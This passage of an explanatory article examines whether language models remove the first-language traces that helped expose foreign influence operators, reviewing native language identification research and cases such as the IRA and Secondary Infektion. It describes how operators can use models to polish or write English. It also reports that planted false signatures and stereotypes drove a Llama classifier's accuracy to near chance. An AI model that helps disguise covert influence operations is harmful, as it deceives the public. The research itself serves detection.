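# Do language models erase the linguistic signs that exposed foreign influence operators?

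## What a writer's first language leaves in English text

People who write in a second language usually leave traces of their first. A Russian speaker may leave out "the", and a German speaker may add a comma where German requires one but English does not. Linguists have long studied these traces to help language teachers, and computer scientists have built software that uses them to guess a writer's first language.

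These traces became politically useful in the 2010s, when groups abroad ran fake American and European accounts on social media. A covert influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, and its operators run the fake accounts, websites and personas. Many operators posed as native speakers of a language that was not their own, and their slips helped investigators link the accounts to people abroad. Operators can now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to correct their English, reword it, translate into it or write it for them. How much of the old evidence the models remove depends on the kind of trace and the kind of help.

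A person's first language (L1) is the one they grew up with. A second language (L2) is one they learned later and are now writing in, even if it is their third or fourth. Linguists call the effect of L1 on L2 cross-linguistic influence. It causes some mistakes, but much of it produces correct sentences that a native speaker would be less likely to write.

### The layers of a text

A writer's first language is most visible in spelling. Russian learners of English sometimes write "stadion" for "stadium", after the Russian word. The example comes from *RILEC* (2026), a collection of more than 18,000 English sentences with errors that trace back to Russian, about a third of them written by real students and the rest synthetic. In *Exploiting Native Language Interference for Native Language Identification*, Markov, Nastase and Strapparava (2022) made a rule for detecting such misspellings, based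 on how many letters one must add, delete or change to turn one word into another. "Inocent" is one letter away from Spanish "inocente", while the correct "innocent" is two away, so the misspelling counts as a hint of Spanish.

A dropped letter is only a hint of the writer's first language, because it may be a typo. *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus* (Acharya, Liebl and colleagues, 2025) compared international students' errors with typos by how far apart the right and wrong keys are on a keyboard. By that measure, several kinds of spelling error, including doubled consonants, looked no different from typos.

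Grammar leaves more systematic traces. Russian has no articles (words like "a" and "the"). DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, a 2018 guide to spotting Russian accounts from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, lists misused articles among the most common signs of a Russian speaker. Misuse includes adding unnecessary articles as well as omitting necessary ones. *Found in Translation* (2017), a study of the traces that source languages leave in translations, cites evidence that speakers of Slavic languages overuse the definite article in German. The sign also fits many other people, because Polish and Latvian lack the definite article too, as DFRLab points out, and so does Chinese. When Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 explain its guesses about writers' first languages, it attributed a Chinese writer's "could serve as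 path for people" to the lack of articles in Chinese.

Russian speakers sometimes leave out English articles because Russian has none, but they also carry Russian features into English. A student who writes "5 billions", for example, has carried over a Russian plural. Errors in English questions can also come from Russian, because Russian speakers mostly ask yes–no questions aloud in the word order of a statement, using only intonation to mark the question. *Polar questions in Russian* (Onoeva and Razguliaeva, 2025) gives the example "Daša vyigrala priz?", word for word "Dasha won prize?", where an English speaker would ask "Did Dasha win a prize?" DFRLab's flat rule that Russian question order does not change is useful but simplified, since Russian also has a form that puts the verb first, followed by the particle "li".

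English speakers also use statement order in questions, but only in certain situations. For example, someone who has just watched a colleague walk in with a plate of food might ask, "The cafeteria is already open?" A Russian speaker who uses that form as a neutral question breaks a convention about when to use it, and a grammar checker may well miss the mistake.

Errors in word choice usually occur because one word in the writer's first language covers two English ones. A student in *RILEC* wrote about a train "overcoming" a distance because the Russian verb *preodolet'* means both to overcome an obstacle and to cover a distance. The first language also influences correct choices. Markov and colleagues cite work by Rabinovich and others showing that non-native speakers choosing among English synonyms lean towards the one that resembles a related word in their own language. A French speaker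 might write "commence", which resembles *commencer*, where a native speaker would write "start".

The last layer is discourse: how a writer orders an argument, addresses the reader and marks what everyone already knows. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) discuss an essay by a Hindi speaker who keeps opening sentences with "As we know". They cautiously suggest that the habit may come from templates taught in some South Asian schools, and note that it fits descriptions of Indian English. The habit alone can hardly identify a Hindi speaker, since *'As we all know'* (2018) examines similar phrases in the academic English of Chinese learners.

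Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, found that German speakers favour "there is" and impersonal phrases such as "one can say", from the German *man kann sagen*. These phrases are correct English, as are most traces of a first language in the work of fluent writers, such as researchers publishing in journals. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, call this "rhetorical transfer", meaning a preference for certain structures that comes from the writer's linguistic and cultural background.

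### Why errors go first

Errors are the easiest traces of a first language to remove because a rule defines them. A corrector can insert a missing "the" without knowing anything about the writer or changing the rest of the sentence. An odd choice of word is harder to fix because the corrector has to guess what the writer meant. Discourse habits break no rule. A single "As we know" is good English and becomes a sign of the writer's first language only when it is repeated across an essay, so a corrector working sentence by sentence has no reason to delete it.

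The Hindi speaker's essay shows the order in which traces of a first language disappear. The student had written that every learner searches "the way how to learn english". A minimal correction, which fixes only errors, gave "searches for the way to learn English". That is grammatical but still sounds faintly foreign, perhaps because it follows a Hindi construction. Uluslu and colleagues then gave the original to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When asked to fix the grammar, it produced "searches for ways to learn English". When asked to rewrite the text, it replaced the student's phrasing with "seeks ways to improve their skills". The phrase "As we know" lasted longer. It opens two of the three sentences that they reproduce from elsewhere in the essay. Both instances remained after the corrections, and one remained after the rewrite.

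People improve in a different order. Learners find English articles hard to master, and Markov and colleagues found that punctuation habits reveal a writer's first language even at high proficiency, as in a German speaker's comma in "the biggest question is , how to". Software can easily fix both, so a trace's persistence in skilled human writers is poor evidence that it will survive machine correction. Markov and colleagues also found a lasting trace in the use of emotionally charged words, where there would be less to correct.

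### Profiling a writer, naming a writer, finding who is behind an account

Suppose an account claims to belong to a nurse in Ohio, but its posts read as if a Russian speaker wrote them. Drawing that conclusion is an example of author profiling, which means inferring an unknown writer's traits, such as first language, region, age or gender, from the text. When the trait is first language, researchers call the task native language identification (NLI). Authorship attribution is the separate task of deciding which individual wrote a text. It normally requires samples of each suspect's writing, whereas profiling requires samples from groups of speakers, and a profile fits everyone in the group.

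Investigators of influence operations also distinguish detection, which is finding that an account or site is deceptive, from attribution, which is finding the organisation or government behind it. Attribution in this sense differs from authorship attribution, which concerns the person who wrote the text.

The Russian habits in the supposed nurse's English help with detection because they clash with her biography. If she had said she moved from Minsk to Cleveland, the same habits would not suggest deceit. They help much less with attribution, because Russian speakers live in many countries and work for many employers, and some of them post pro-Russian opinions unpaid. For this reason, DFRLab distinguishes a Russian account from a pro-Kremlin one, and considers linguistic signs generally insufficient to expose a troll, meaning here an operator who poses as a citizen of another country. It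 advises combining them with the account's record of repeating Russian government positions on events such as the annexation of Crimea, and even then it treats the conclusion only as likely. It also warns that someone who wants to pass for a Russian troll can leave out articles on purpose, because missing articles are such a familiar sign.

### Four ways to use a language model

An operator can bring a model in at different points, and evidence about one use does not carry over to the others.

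| Use | What the operator supplies | What the model does | Where the first language may still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | An English draft | Fixes errors, and often smooths the phrasing | Word choice, sentence structure, discourse habits |
| Paraphrasing | An English draft | Restates the whole text | Some discourse habits, the order of ideas, content |
| Translating | A text in the first language | Produces all of the English | Structure carried over from the source text, content |
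| Writing from an instruction | A request, in any language | Produces both the text and the English | Content, and the instruction itself |

There is no sharp boundary between correcting a text and paraphrasing it. Researchers distinguish minimal edits, which only restore grammaticality, from fluency edits, which also make the phrasing more natural, and both from paraphrases, but ordinary users do not make these distinctions. Uluslu and colleagues requested corrections with the prompt "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors", and models given such a request routinely make fluency edits as well. An operator who wants only a grammar check may therefore lose a good deal of their own phrasing. For paraphrases, Uluslu and colleagues asked the model to make the text "sound natural and fluent" while keeping its meaning and tone and adding no information.

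Translation differs from both because the operator writes no English, so any foreign trace comes from the source text and the way the model handles it. Older research gives reasons to expect that these traces could survive or fade. *Found in Translation* (2017) reports that source-language traces in texts translated into English were strong enough to reconstruct the family tree of the source languages. But translations also tend to be simpler and more standardised than original writing, and Utami and Sasano describe machine output as drifting towards the style that dominates the system's training data. The 2017 study predates ChatGPT by five years and cannot show which effect is stronger in a current model.

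An operator who gives a model an instruction rather than a draft may write no English. For example, the operator might ask in Russian for ten angry comments about fuel prices, written as if by Ohio voters. There is then no second-language writing for cross-linguistic influence to affect. If an analyst finds no sign of Russian in those comments, that doesn't show how well models erase such signs, because there was no draft to erase them from.

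Any remaining signal must be in the content or the instruction. The content includes the choice of topic, the claims, and any wrong assumption about Ohio. The language of the instruction, or errors in its English, may plainly reveal the author's first language, but the public normally sees only the comments. The company that runs the model may be able to see both the comments and the instruction.

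People use models in more varied ways than the table covers. They reject some of a model's edits, ask for changes to one passage and put their own wording back in, which Uluslu and colleagues acknowledge their single-pass experiments don't capture. An operator who touches up a generated comment before posting it adds a little second-language English to a text that had none.

### Passing for a local

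An operator with flawless English must still pass as a member of a community they do not belong to. Correct grammar is a small part of this cultural mimicry. A grammar checker would not flag a self-described Manchester football fan who complains about "the soccer schedule", or one who explains to other fans who the club's manager is. How a writer frames shared knowledge also matters, because members of a community leave unsaid what they all know, and an outsider has to guess what that is.

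Correct English can weaken an operator's disguise. Utami and Sasano describe models as steering text towards American conventions, which suits an American persona better than a British one. A polished paragraph also looks out of place in a thread where everyone else types in lower case. A model could be good at removing foreign features from a draft but poor at adding the local ones, some of them nonstandard, that mimicry requires.

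The content of an operator's own draft can also reveal the writer's background. Uluslu and colleagues observe that anecdotes about a writer's outlook or customs are difficult to neutralise entirely, even with names and places masked. An operator who gives the model an instruction instead of a draft avoids that problem, provided that either the operator or the model knows enough about the place the writer claims to be from, such as Manchester, to invent anecdotes that people there would believe.

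## How software identifies a writer's first language, 2005–2025

A person who notices Russian habits in the English of someone posing as an Ohio nurse probably knows some Russian. Software can make the same guess without any knowledge of Russian, provided it has enough English texts by people whose first languages are on record. The usual method dates from 2005, when Koppel, Schler and Zigdon published *Determining an Author's Native Language by Mining a Text for Errors*. Their program sorted English essays by students from Russia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, France and Spain, and chose the right language about 80% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

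### Turning an essay into a guess

The method starts with a labelled corpus, a collection of texts each marked with its writer's first language. Koppel and colleagues used part of the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE), a collection of essays by university students.

A program then turns each text into a list of numbers, called features. Most of them are simple counts:

- Word n-grams are runs of n words, such as "in the" or "as we know".
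- Character n-grams are runs of letters, spaces and punctuation. A long run can take in the end of one word and the start of the next, so it records spelling, word endings and word order at once.
- Part-of-speech n-grams are runs of grammatical categories. "She bought car" gives pronoun–verb–noun, while "She bought a car" gives pronoun–verb–article–noun.
- Function words are the few hundred small words, such as "of", "which" and "the", that hold sentences together. Writers choose them with little thought, and they depend less on the topic than nouns do.
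- Error types are counts of particular mistakes, such as a doubled consonant. Koppel and colleagues counted eight kinds of spelling error.

Error counts usually come from automatic spelling and grammar checkers because labelling errors by hand is slow. Acharya and colleagues estimate that labelling a million words takes 2,000 to 5,000 hours of expert work.

The next step is training, in which a learning program gives every feature a weight for each language. If Spanish speakers produce a certain run of letters more often than everyone else, that run gets a positive weight for Spanish. To classify a new essay, the software multiplies each feature's count by its weight, adds up the results for each language and picks the language with the highest total. Researchers call this a linear classifier because it only weighs and adds. The most popular kind, the support vector machine (SVM), sets the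 weights to leave the widest possible gap between the training essays of one language and those of the others.

Finally, researchers test the classifier on essays left out of its training data, ideally by writers whose work was left out entirely. If the same person's essays appeared in both the training and test sets, the software might succeed by recognising that person's habits (authorship attribution) rather than signs of their first language.

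### TOEFL11 and the shared tasks

For years, research groups used different languages and data, so it was hard to tell which features worked best. In 2013, 29 teams joined a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data. *A Report on the First Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Tetreault, Blanchard and Cahill, 2013) describes the corpus they used, TOEFL11. It contains 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages. Four of these are western European (German, French, Spanish and Italian), and the others are Turkish, Arabic, Hindi, Telugu, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. The essays average 348 words, and each essay answers one of eight set questions. TOEFL11 became the standard benchmark, although it includes no Russian speakers.

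The best team in 2013 correctly identified the writer's first language in 83.6% of the test essays, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. A second competition in 2017 used the same languages and new test essays, and the best score was 88.2% (Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues, 2017, *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task*). Simple methods did surprisingly well. An SVM that counted only single words scored 71.1%, and one of the seven systems tied for first place scored 87.6% by counting only runs of one to nine characters.

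Many of the remaining mistakes were near misses. When the 2017 organisers counted each team's answer as a vote, the correct language was among the two with the most votes for about 95% of the essays. Classifiers confuse Hindi and Telugu more than any other pair, perhaps because their speakers learn the same Indian variety of English.

Explicit error counts turned out to matter little, despite the title of the 2005 paper. Only three of the 2013 teams used spelling features. Markov and colleagues cite two studies in which such features added 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points to what the other features achieved. The gains were small partly because character n-grams already pick up misspellings, so these figures don't show that errors carry no information. But they suggest that a classifier still has a good deal of evidence to use after a spelling checker has corrected the text.

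The scores also depended on training and test essays being alike. In one track of the 2013 competition, teams could train on anything except TOEFL11 and then had to classify TOEFL11 essays. The best score was 56.5%, compared with 83.6% in the main track. Only three teams entered, and most had less training data than in the main track. Some of the data was also a poor match for the essays: for Hindi and Telugu, one team resorted to news articles, tweets and machine-translated blogs. Still, classifying posts by an unknown account is more like this track than the main one, because no one can supply a thousand labelled texts of exactly the right kind.

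### How weak clues add up

A single clue to a writer's first language is usually weak, so classifiers become accurate by combining many. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose an investigator looks for three features in some short posts to tell whether a Russian speaker or a native English speaker wrote them. The numbers below are invented.

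| Feature | Share of posts by Russian speakers | Share of posts by native speakers | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing article | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| A comma before "that" ("I think, that") | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.95 |
| A neutral question in statement order | 5% | 2.5% | 2 | 0.97 |

A post with a missing article and neither of the other features has a combined ratio of 3 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 2.8, so a Russian speaker is nearly three times as likely as a native speaker to write such a post. The two groups are rarely equally common, so the ratio has to be combined with their shares of the discussion. If one account in a hundred belongs to a Russian speaker, the odds that a Russian speaker wrote the post are 1 to 99 before reading it and 2.8 to 99 afterwards, which is a probability of about 3%.

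Suppose forty posts by the same person include twelve with a missing article, four with the comma and two with the question. Multiplying the ratios for all forty posts, including the ratios for absent features, gives about 1,600. This raises the same starting odds of 1 to 99 to about 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, even though no single post is more suspicious than before.

Multiplying can overstate the evidence because it assumes that the features are independent, and a careless typist may drop articles and misplace commas in the same post. A trained classifier partly corrects for this because training sets all its weights together. Otherwise it works in much the same way, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the classifier's weights correspond to those logarithms.

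The ratio also depends on which groups are compared, and the figure of 1,600 is only for Russian speakers against native speakers. If Polish speakers leave out articles and add commas as often as Russian speakers do, the same forty posts provide little evidence that the writer's first language is Russian rather than Polish.

Real classifiers also do worse with less text. The 2017 competition included transcripts of spoken answers, which averaged 90 words, compared with 316 for the essays. The single-word SVM scored 71.1% on the essays and 54.6% on the transcripts, but Malmasi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from length and how much from the difference between speech and writing.

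### Topic bias and masking

A classifier uses any feature that separates the groups in its training data, even if it has nothing to do with cross-linguistic influence. Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, note that French writers are more likely to use the word "Paris" and Dutch writers the word "canal". Such words may well identify the writer's country, but they don't show how the writer's first language shapes their English, and they stop working when the subject changes.

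Early research suffered badly from flaws in its standard corpus, the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE). For several topics, speakers of a single language had written all the essays, so a program could appear to identify the writer's language when it had only learned the topic. Some character-encoding errors also occurred only in essays from certain language groups, which a program could also use. Brooke and Hirst (2012) presented strong evidence against judging a classifier by its performance on held-out ICLE essays.

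TOEFL11 was meant to solve the problem by spreading the same eight questions across all eleven groups, but the spread is uneven. Of the 1,100 Italian essays, 12 answer one question and 187 answer another. One team in the 2017 competition left all the essays on one question out of the training data and found that accuracy could drop considerably, depending on the question.

A common remedy is named entity masking. A program replaces the names of people, places and organisations with tags, so that "I moved from Minsk to Cleveland" becomes "I moved from PLACE to PLACE". Masking removes names such as "Paris" but not ordinary nouns such as "canal".

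Uluslu and Schneider replaced nearly every content word with its part of speech, keeping only function words, a few very general verbs and the punctuation. "Make products seem much better!" became "make N seem much J !". They gave TOEFL11 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. It correctly identified the writer's first language for 96.5% of the essays with the full text and 55.2% with the masked text, where guessing would give 25%.

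The masking also hid genuine traces of the first language, such as French words that resemble English ones, so topic can't explain the whole loss. After training on masked essays, a much smaller Llama model still reached 89.2%, and it scored 90.3% when tested on essays from ICLE instead. An SVM that counted part-of-speech sequences fell from 76.2% to 62.1% with the same change of test essays. Masked text can therefore reveal a first language quite reliably, but a general-purpose model needs training to use it.

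### Fluent writers and informal text

People who take English tests make many mistakes and write in complete paragraphs, unlike most people on social media. Goldin and colleagues therefore studied Reddit, a discussion site where the non-native writers in their sample wrote nearly native English. They selected users of forums about Europe who displayed their country next to their name, and treated the country's main language as the user's first language. To check this, they looked at a thread that had asked people to comment in their native language. Of 572 users, 84% wrote in the expected language, and some of the mismatches were errors by the language-recognition software.

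The researchers split each user's posts into chunks of 100 sentences (very roughly 1,500 words). Their classifier distinguished native from non-native writers with up to 92% accuracy and identified a writer's first language, out of 23, with up to 69% accuracy. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so 69% is a strong result for such fluent writers.

The best scores drew on both the text and facts about the account, including which forums the user posted in. Markov and colleagues reported that, with text alone, the best single type of feature was runs of three characters, at 62%. Some features that seemed linguistic turned out to reflect content. Goldin and colleagues expected spelling errors to show the influence of the first language, but many of the "misspellings" were foreign words.

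Results from other sites vary widely. Markov and colleagues report a score of 72% for twelve languages on Twitter, but only 49% and 37% in two competitions to identify six Indian languages from Facebook comments. The Facebook scores suggest that a method that separates German from Turkish may not separate neighbouring languages whose speakers share a variety of English.

Nicholls and Alperin (2025), in *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*, tested how well a model trained on essays works on Reddit comments. They took a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the TOEFL11 essays. They then used it to classify Reddit users from six backgrounds: French, German, Italian, Spanish, Turkish and Indian. They masked names in the comments, because users of these forums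 often discuss their own countries, and joined each user's comments into texts of about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words).

The model correctly identified the first language of 78.7% of the Reddit users, compared with 46.3% without the fine-tuning. Training on exam essays evidently helped it with informal text too. Training on Reddit and testing on essays produced even higher accuracy, 93.8% for five languages. Nicholls and Alperin suggest that exam takers' first languages are easier to identify because they make more errors. They also caution that the Reddit comments may have been in Llama's original training data.

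Accuracy on Reddit text kept rising with length until about 1,200 tokens. Length also mattered in a simpler test, in which the model only had to tell native from non-native writers. After training on Reddit text, it got 98.7% right with 1,200 tokens and 87.6% with 150. On 150-token essays from a different collection, it got 75% right, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Language models as classifiers

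Until about 2020, SVMs with carefully chosen features beat neural networks at this task. In *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024), Ng and Markov list the best SVM at 88.6% on TOEFL11 and BERT, an early language model from Google, at 80.8%. GPT-2 was the first language model to beat the SVMs, at 89.0%. In 2020, researchers trained a separate copy of it on each language group's essays, then assigned each new essay to the group whose copy predicted its wording best.

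*Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* then tested GPT-4 without training it for the task. Zhang and Salle gave the model each essay with the list of eleven languages and asked for the writer's first language. It was right 91.7% of the time, a record in 2023. Accuracy rose with essay length and levelled off at around 1,250 characters, or about 250 words. With fewer than 100 characters, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 often declined to answer.

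Some of GPT-4's explanations for its answers were wrong. One explanation listed "interest" spelled as "interest" among a writer's misspellings. Uluslu and Schneider add that models often choose a language first and then produce a plausible justification. An investigator who quoted such an explanation as the reason for the identification could mislead readers even if the identification was correct.

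The company that runs GPT-4 can change it at any time, and outsiders cannot inspect its training data. Ng and Markov therefore also tested five smaller models that anyone can download. Without fine-tuning, these scored between 13.6% and 56.8% on TOEFL11. Gemma, a Google model, answered "French" for most essays, but after fine-tuning it reached 90.3%. On a set of ICLE essays covering seven languages, including Russian, which TOEFL11 lacks, fine-tuned Gemma scored 96.6% and GPT-4 scored 95.5%. Most errors there were between neighbouring languages. GPT-4 misidentified some Bulgarian writers as Russian, and Gemma misidentified some Czech and Russian writers as Bulgarian.

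These scores may be somewhat inflated, because a model may have seen the test essays during its original training. Zhang and Salle thought this unlikely for TOEFL11, which is available to researchers but not posted publicly. But Ng and Markov suspected that one of the Llama models had seen the ICLE essays, since it did unusually well on them without fine-tuning and improved little with fine-tuning.

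The newest results, from October 2026, avoid asking the model for an answer. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a sentence in front of each essay: "An English learner whose first language is German wrote the following text". They then measured how probable the model found each token of the essay, given that sentence and everything before it. The score for German is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

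S(German) = log p(token 1 | German) + log p(token 2 | German, token 1) + …

They repeated this for every language on the list and chose the one with the highest score. The difference between two scores, such as S(German) − S(French), approximates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The method is the same as in the toy calculation, except that the model supplies the probabilities and every token counts as a clue.

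With names and non-English words masked, Llama 3.1 70B identified the writer's first language in 96.0% of TOEFL11 essays from nine languages. It scored 92.0% on shorter essays from Write & Improve, an online service for learners, and 84.1% on transcripts of speech in six languages. All three scores are slightly above the previous records. The Write & Improve essays and the transcripts were not public when Meta released the model, so it is unlikely to have seen them in training. Accuracy rose with text length, and much of the gain came between 50 and 150 words. The study's computing cost less than $20, so expense is no longer an obstacle.

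Uluslu and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which properties of a text produce these scores. The scores evidently depend on more than grammatical errors, since in related experiments by some of the same researchers, models could still often identify the writer's first language after software had corrected the errors.

### What the tests leave out

An investigator does not know in advance which first languages are possible, but a classifier trained on TOEFL11 can choose from only eleven. It will assign a Ukrainian speaker's post to Arabic, Turkish or one of the other nine. Language models can work without a fixed list, and when Zhang and Salle removed it, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 86.7%. But the essays still came from the same eleven groups, all speakers of large languages with many learners of English. GPT-4 wrongly attributed seven of the 1,100 essays to Russian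 speakers, including five by Turkish speakers.

The TOEFL11 dataset also contains no essays by native speakers. A fake American account claims to belong to a native speaker, so an investigator's classifier must be able to recognize when that claim is true. When GPT-3.5 was free to give any answer, it attributed 126 of the essays to native speakers, mostly essays by Hindi and Telugu speakers. Mistaking a native speaker for a non-native one is more worrying because it casts suspicion on innocent people. Nicholls and Alperin's model was 87.6% accurate on short Reddit texts. If its error rate is the same for native and non-native speakers, it would wrongly flag about 124 of every 1,000 native speakers. Even a correct flag shows only that the writer learned English later in life, as millions of Americans did.

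Influence operators, unlike exam takers, have reason to disguise where they come from. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025), Uluslu, Kew and colleagues added false clues to the end of TOEFL11 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. The clues were either signatures with a name and address from the wrong country or stereotyped remarks, such as a fondness for drinking espresso standing at the bar. Although they told the models to ignore such clues, the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 96.5 out of 100 to 24.6 with the false signatures and 31.0 with the false stereotypes, about what guessing would achieve.

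Masking names restored the score to 95.6 for the signatures but didn't help with the stereotypes, which contained no names. The researchers then divided the work among several copies of the model. Each examined one kind of linguistic evidence without being told the purpose, and a final copy combined their reports. This arrangement scored about 73 with or without false clues, 23 points below the simple approach on honest essays. An operator who keeps mentioning Fourth of July barbecues is supplying this kind of false clue, so the lower score is probably the better guide to what an investigator can expect from a language model.

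Social media posts are also short. A 30-word post is far too short for any of these classifiers to work well, and it would take about thirty such posts to reach the length at which Nicholls and Alperin's results levelled off. An investigator can join an account's posts together, as they did, but this assumes that one person wrote them all. That is generally true of Reddit accounts, but several employees on different shifts may share an account run by an organisation, and they may copy some of its posts from real Americans. Researchers who later trained classifiers on posts from known troll accounts had the right kind of text, but no record of who wrote each post.

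## The language errors that pointed to foreign operators, 2014–2022

In the best-known exposures of the 2010s, investigators looked for foreign errors by reading posts rather than by training classifiers. They nearly always had other evidence, and language was seldom the first clue. It was more useful for supporting technical evidence and for showing that a post or document could not have come from the person named on it.

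### Errors by known trolls

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St. Petersburg, ran thousands of fake accounts between 2014 and 2017, many posing as Americans. For its 2018 guide, DFRLab collected errors from accounts already known to be Russian. Many of the errors came from an archive of over 200,000 posts that NBC News had recovered.

One account tweeted in June 2015, "We need fight the terrorism", adding "the" where English needs no article. Another warned in February 2016 that under Hillary Clinton, America would "burn in flames of a shame". An Instagram account called Muslim_Voice objected to children having "to walk on streets with the sign like this", where a native speaker would write "the streets" and "a sign". Some questions kept the word order of statements, such as "Why I need a credit card?" and, about a supposed phosphorus leak in Idaho, "Why our government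 doesn't send us some help?!"

DFRLab counts "what do you watching, guys?", a line from a 2014 hoax video, as the same error. But the speaker did change the word order, and instead mixed "do you watch" with "are you watching", a mistake that learners with many different first languages might make.

These examples show that Russian operators made such errors, but not that the errors would have exposed them. DFRLab picked the posts from accounts it already knew about, and doesn't report how many posts contained errors or how often real Americans make the same ones. Both figures are needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. An American writing in a hurry could also have written another of its examples, "I want chaos to be over!" Statistical tests of the trolls' language were done separately.

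When DFRLab identified a suspected troll itself, it relied on signs other than language errors. The account @IamJohnSmith claimed to be English and based in London. DFRLab noticed it after it attacked a British member of parliament who had said that Russia had a history of interfering in elections. Between March and December 2017, the account posted about 11,000 times, or 37 times a day. It often shared stories from the Russian state broadcaster RT, repeated Kremlin claims about Nazis in Ukraine, and interacted with two known troll accounts. DFRLab concluded that the account was probably a Russian posing as an Englishman, and mentioned no errors in its English. If the account's English was good, a search for missing articles ("a" and "the") would have missed it.

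### Secondary Infektion

Language played a larger part in the investigation of Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that took unusual care to hide its technical traces. The operation ran from January 2014 until at least early 2020. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020), a study for the social network analysis company Graphika, found at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms. A typical item described a scandal between Western governments, with a forged letter or screenshot as proof. The operators usually posted each item from a new account, which they abandoned within an hour.

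Nimmo and colleagues list three errors typical of Russian speakers. The phrase "first the Europe, then the world" has an unnecessary article, and the headline "Why the truth is concealed?" keeps the word order of a statement. The operators also misplaced a possessive, writing "3.15 million Germany's new citizens" instead of "Germany's 3.15 million new citizens". IRA accounts had made the same kinds of errors, but Nimmo and colleagues call the errors "wholly insufficient for attribution alone" and use them only as corroboration.

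The main evidence came from Facebook, which found the first group of accounts in May 2019 and used technical signals to trace them to Russia. The operation's targets fitted that conclusion. It began attacking Turkey on 1 December 2015, a week after Turkish forces shot down a Russian jet. Four of its Twitter accounts, supposedly run by people in Europe and the United States, posted mostly from Monday to Friday, at times that matched Moscow working hours.

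The case for a Russian origin would therefore hold without the language errors. Nimmo and colleagues could not identify the organisation responsible even with those errors as evidence.

The errors also helped investigators recognise new posts by the same operation. Since most accounts posted only once, finding one account did not lead to the next. Nimmo and colleagues looked for a combination of throwaway accounts, forged documents, familiar websites and the same linguistic quirks. One forgery from July 2017, supposedly by a NATO centre in Latvia, warned of "the Russian hackers acting on the order of Swedish Democrats party". Despite the surprising message, they concluded from the English and the method of publication that it was probably the operation's work.

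Other investigators used errors in the same way. In April 2020, the security company Recorded Future described a new set of suspicious posts in *Intent to Infekt*. The report listed errors typical of Russian speakers among several features that the posts shared with Secondary Infektion. An error can help link posts to an operation even if it doesn't reliably reveal the writer's first language. It only has to be common in the operation's known posts and fairly rare elsewhere.

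Bad English alone was not enough to link a post to Secondary Infektion. In 2015, a website called the Black Defense Foundation, which gave an address in Havana, claimed to speak for African Americans, whom it described as "tired out with living under oppression of whites". Nimmo and colleagues concluded with moderate confidence that Secondary Infektion had created the site, mainly because several of the operation's known personas had shared, translated or expanded posts from it that almost nobody else had noticed.

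### Forged documents

Language errors were most revealing in forged documents, because readers knew how well the supposed authors wrote. An article forged in the name of Dominic Grieve, a former attorney general of the United Kingdom, contained the phrase "stability of the foreign policy is pivotal when estimating democracy development". An immigrant with an anonymous account might write like that, but Grieve almost certainly would not. Graphika's *Highlights*, a chapter of the study also published separately, describes a supposed French official document written in clumsy, ungrammatical French.

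In 2016, Ukraine's finance minister, Natalia Jaresko, found a forged letter in her name. She corrected its formatting on Twitter and pointed out its poor English. Her denial that she had written it was stronger evidence of forgery than any error, and in several other cases Graphika asked the supposed authors. None of this evidence identified the forgers.

Some forgeries also got names wrong, a mistake that better English would not have prevented and a grammar check would not have caught. A letter supposedly from the head of the Swedish Defence Research Agency gave his name as Jan-Olof Lindt instead of Jan-Olof Lind. Another misspelled the name of Spain's foreign minister in his signature block.

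### How readers reacted

Few people believed Secondary Infektion's stories, but it is hard to tell how much the language contributed to this. Graphika's *The Techniques*, another chapter of the study, describes non-native errors in every language except Russian. It suggests that these errors were probably one reason the stories failed to catch on in the other languages.

The evidence that readers rejected posts because of their language is mostly Graphika's inference. Nimmo and colleagues repeatedly found readers questioning the stories, making fun of them or accusing the posters of being Russian trolls. One German reader asked a persona whether it worked in a troll factory, and another told a persona that, unlike it, they were not Russian pawns. Neither reader mentioned grammar, and a story that suits the Kremlin can arouse suspicion even when the German is perfect.

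The operators also failed because they used a new account, with no followers, for almost every post. Many Reddit forums automatically rejected posts from accounts created that day. People who never saw a post could not have objected to its English. Graphika's *UK Trade Leaks & Secondary Infektion*, from December 2019, notes that real users mocked some of the stories but ignored many others.

The operation's one great success also began with a post in bad English. In October 2019, it published apparently genuine documents about trade talks between the UK and the US, with an introduction that included the words "Great Britain is standing on her knees". Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition Labour Party, presented the documents to the public shortly before a general election, and the press covered them widely. Nimmo and colleagues think the leak spread only after someone emailed it to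 activists and to Labour. The quality of the introduction mattered little once the documents had reached people with an audience.

Better English would have removed one reason to distrust the operation's posts, but it would not have given the accounts any followers or made the forged scandals more plausible.

### The hacker who claimed to be Romanian
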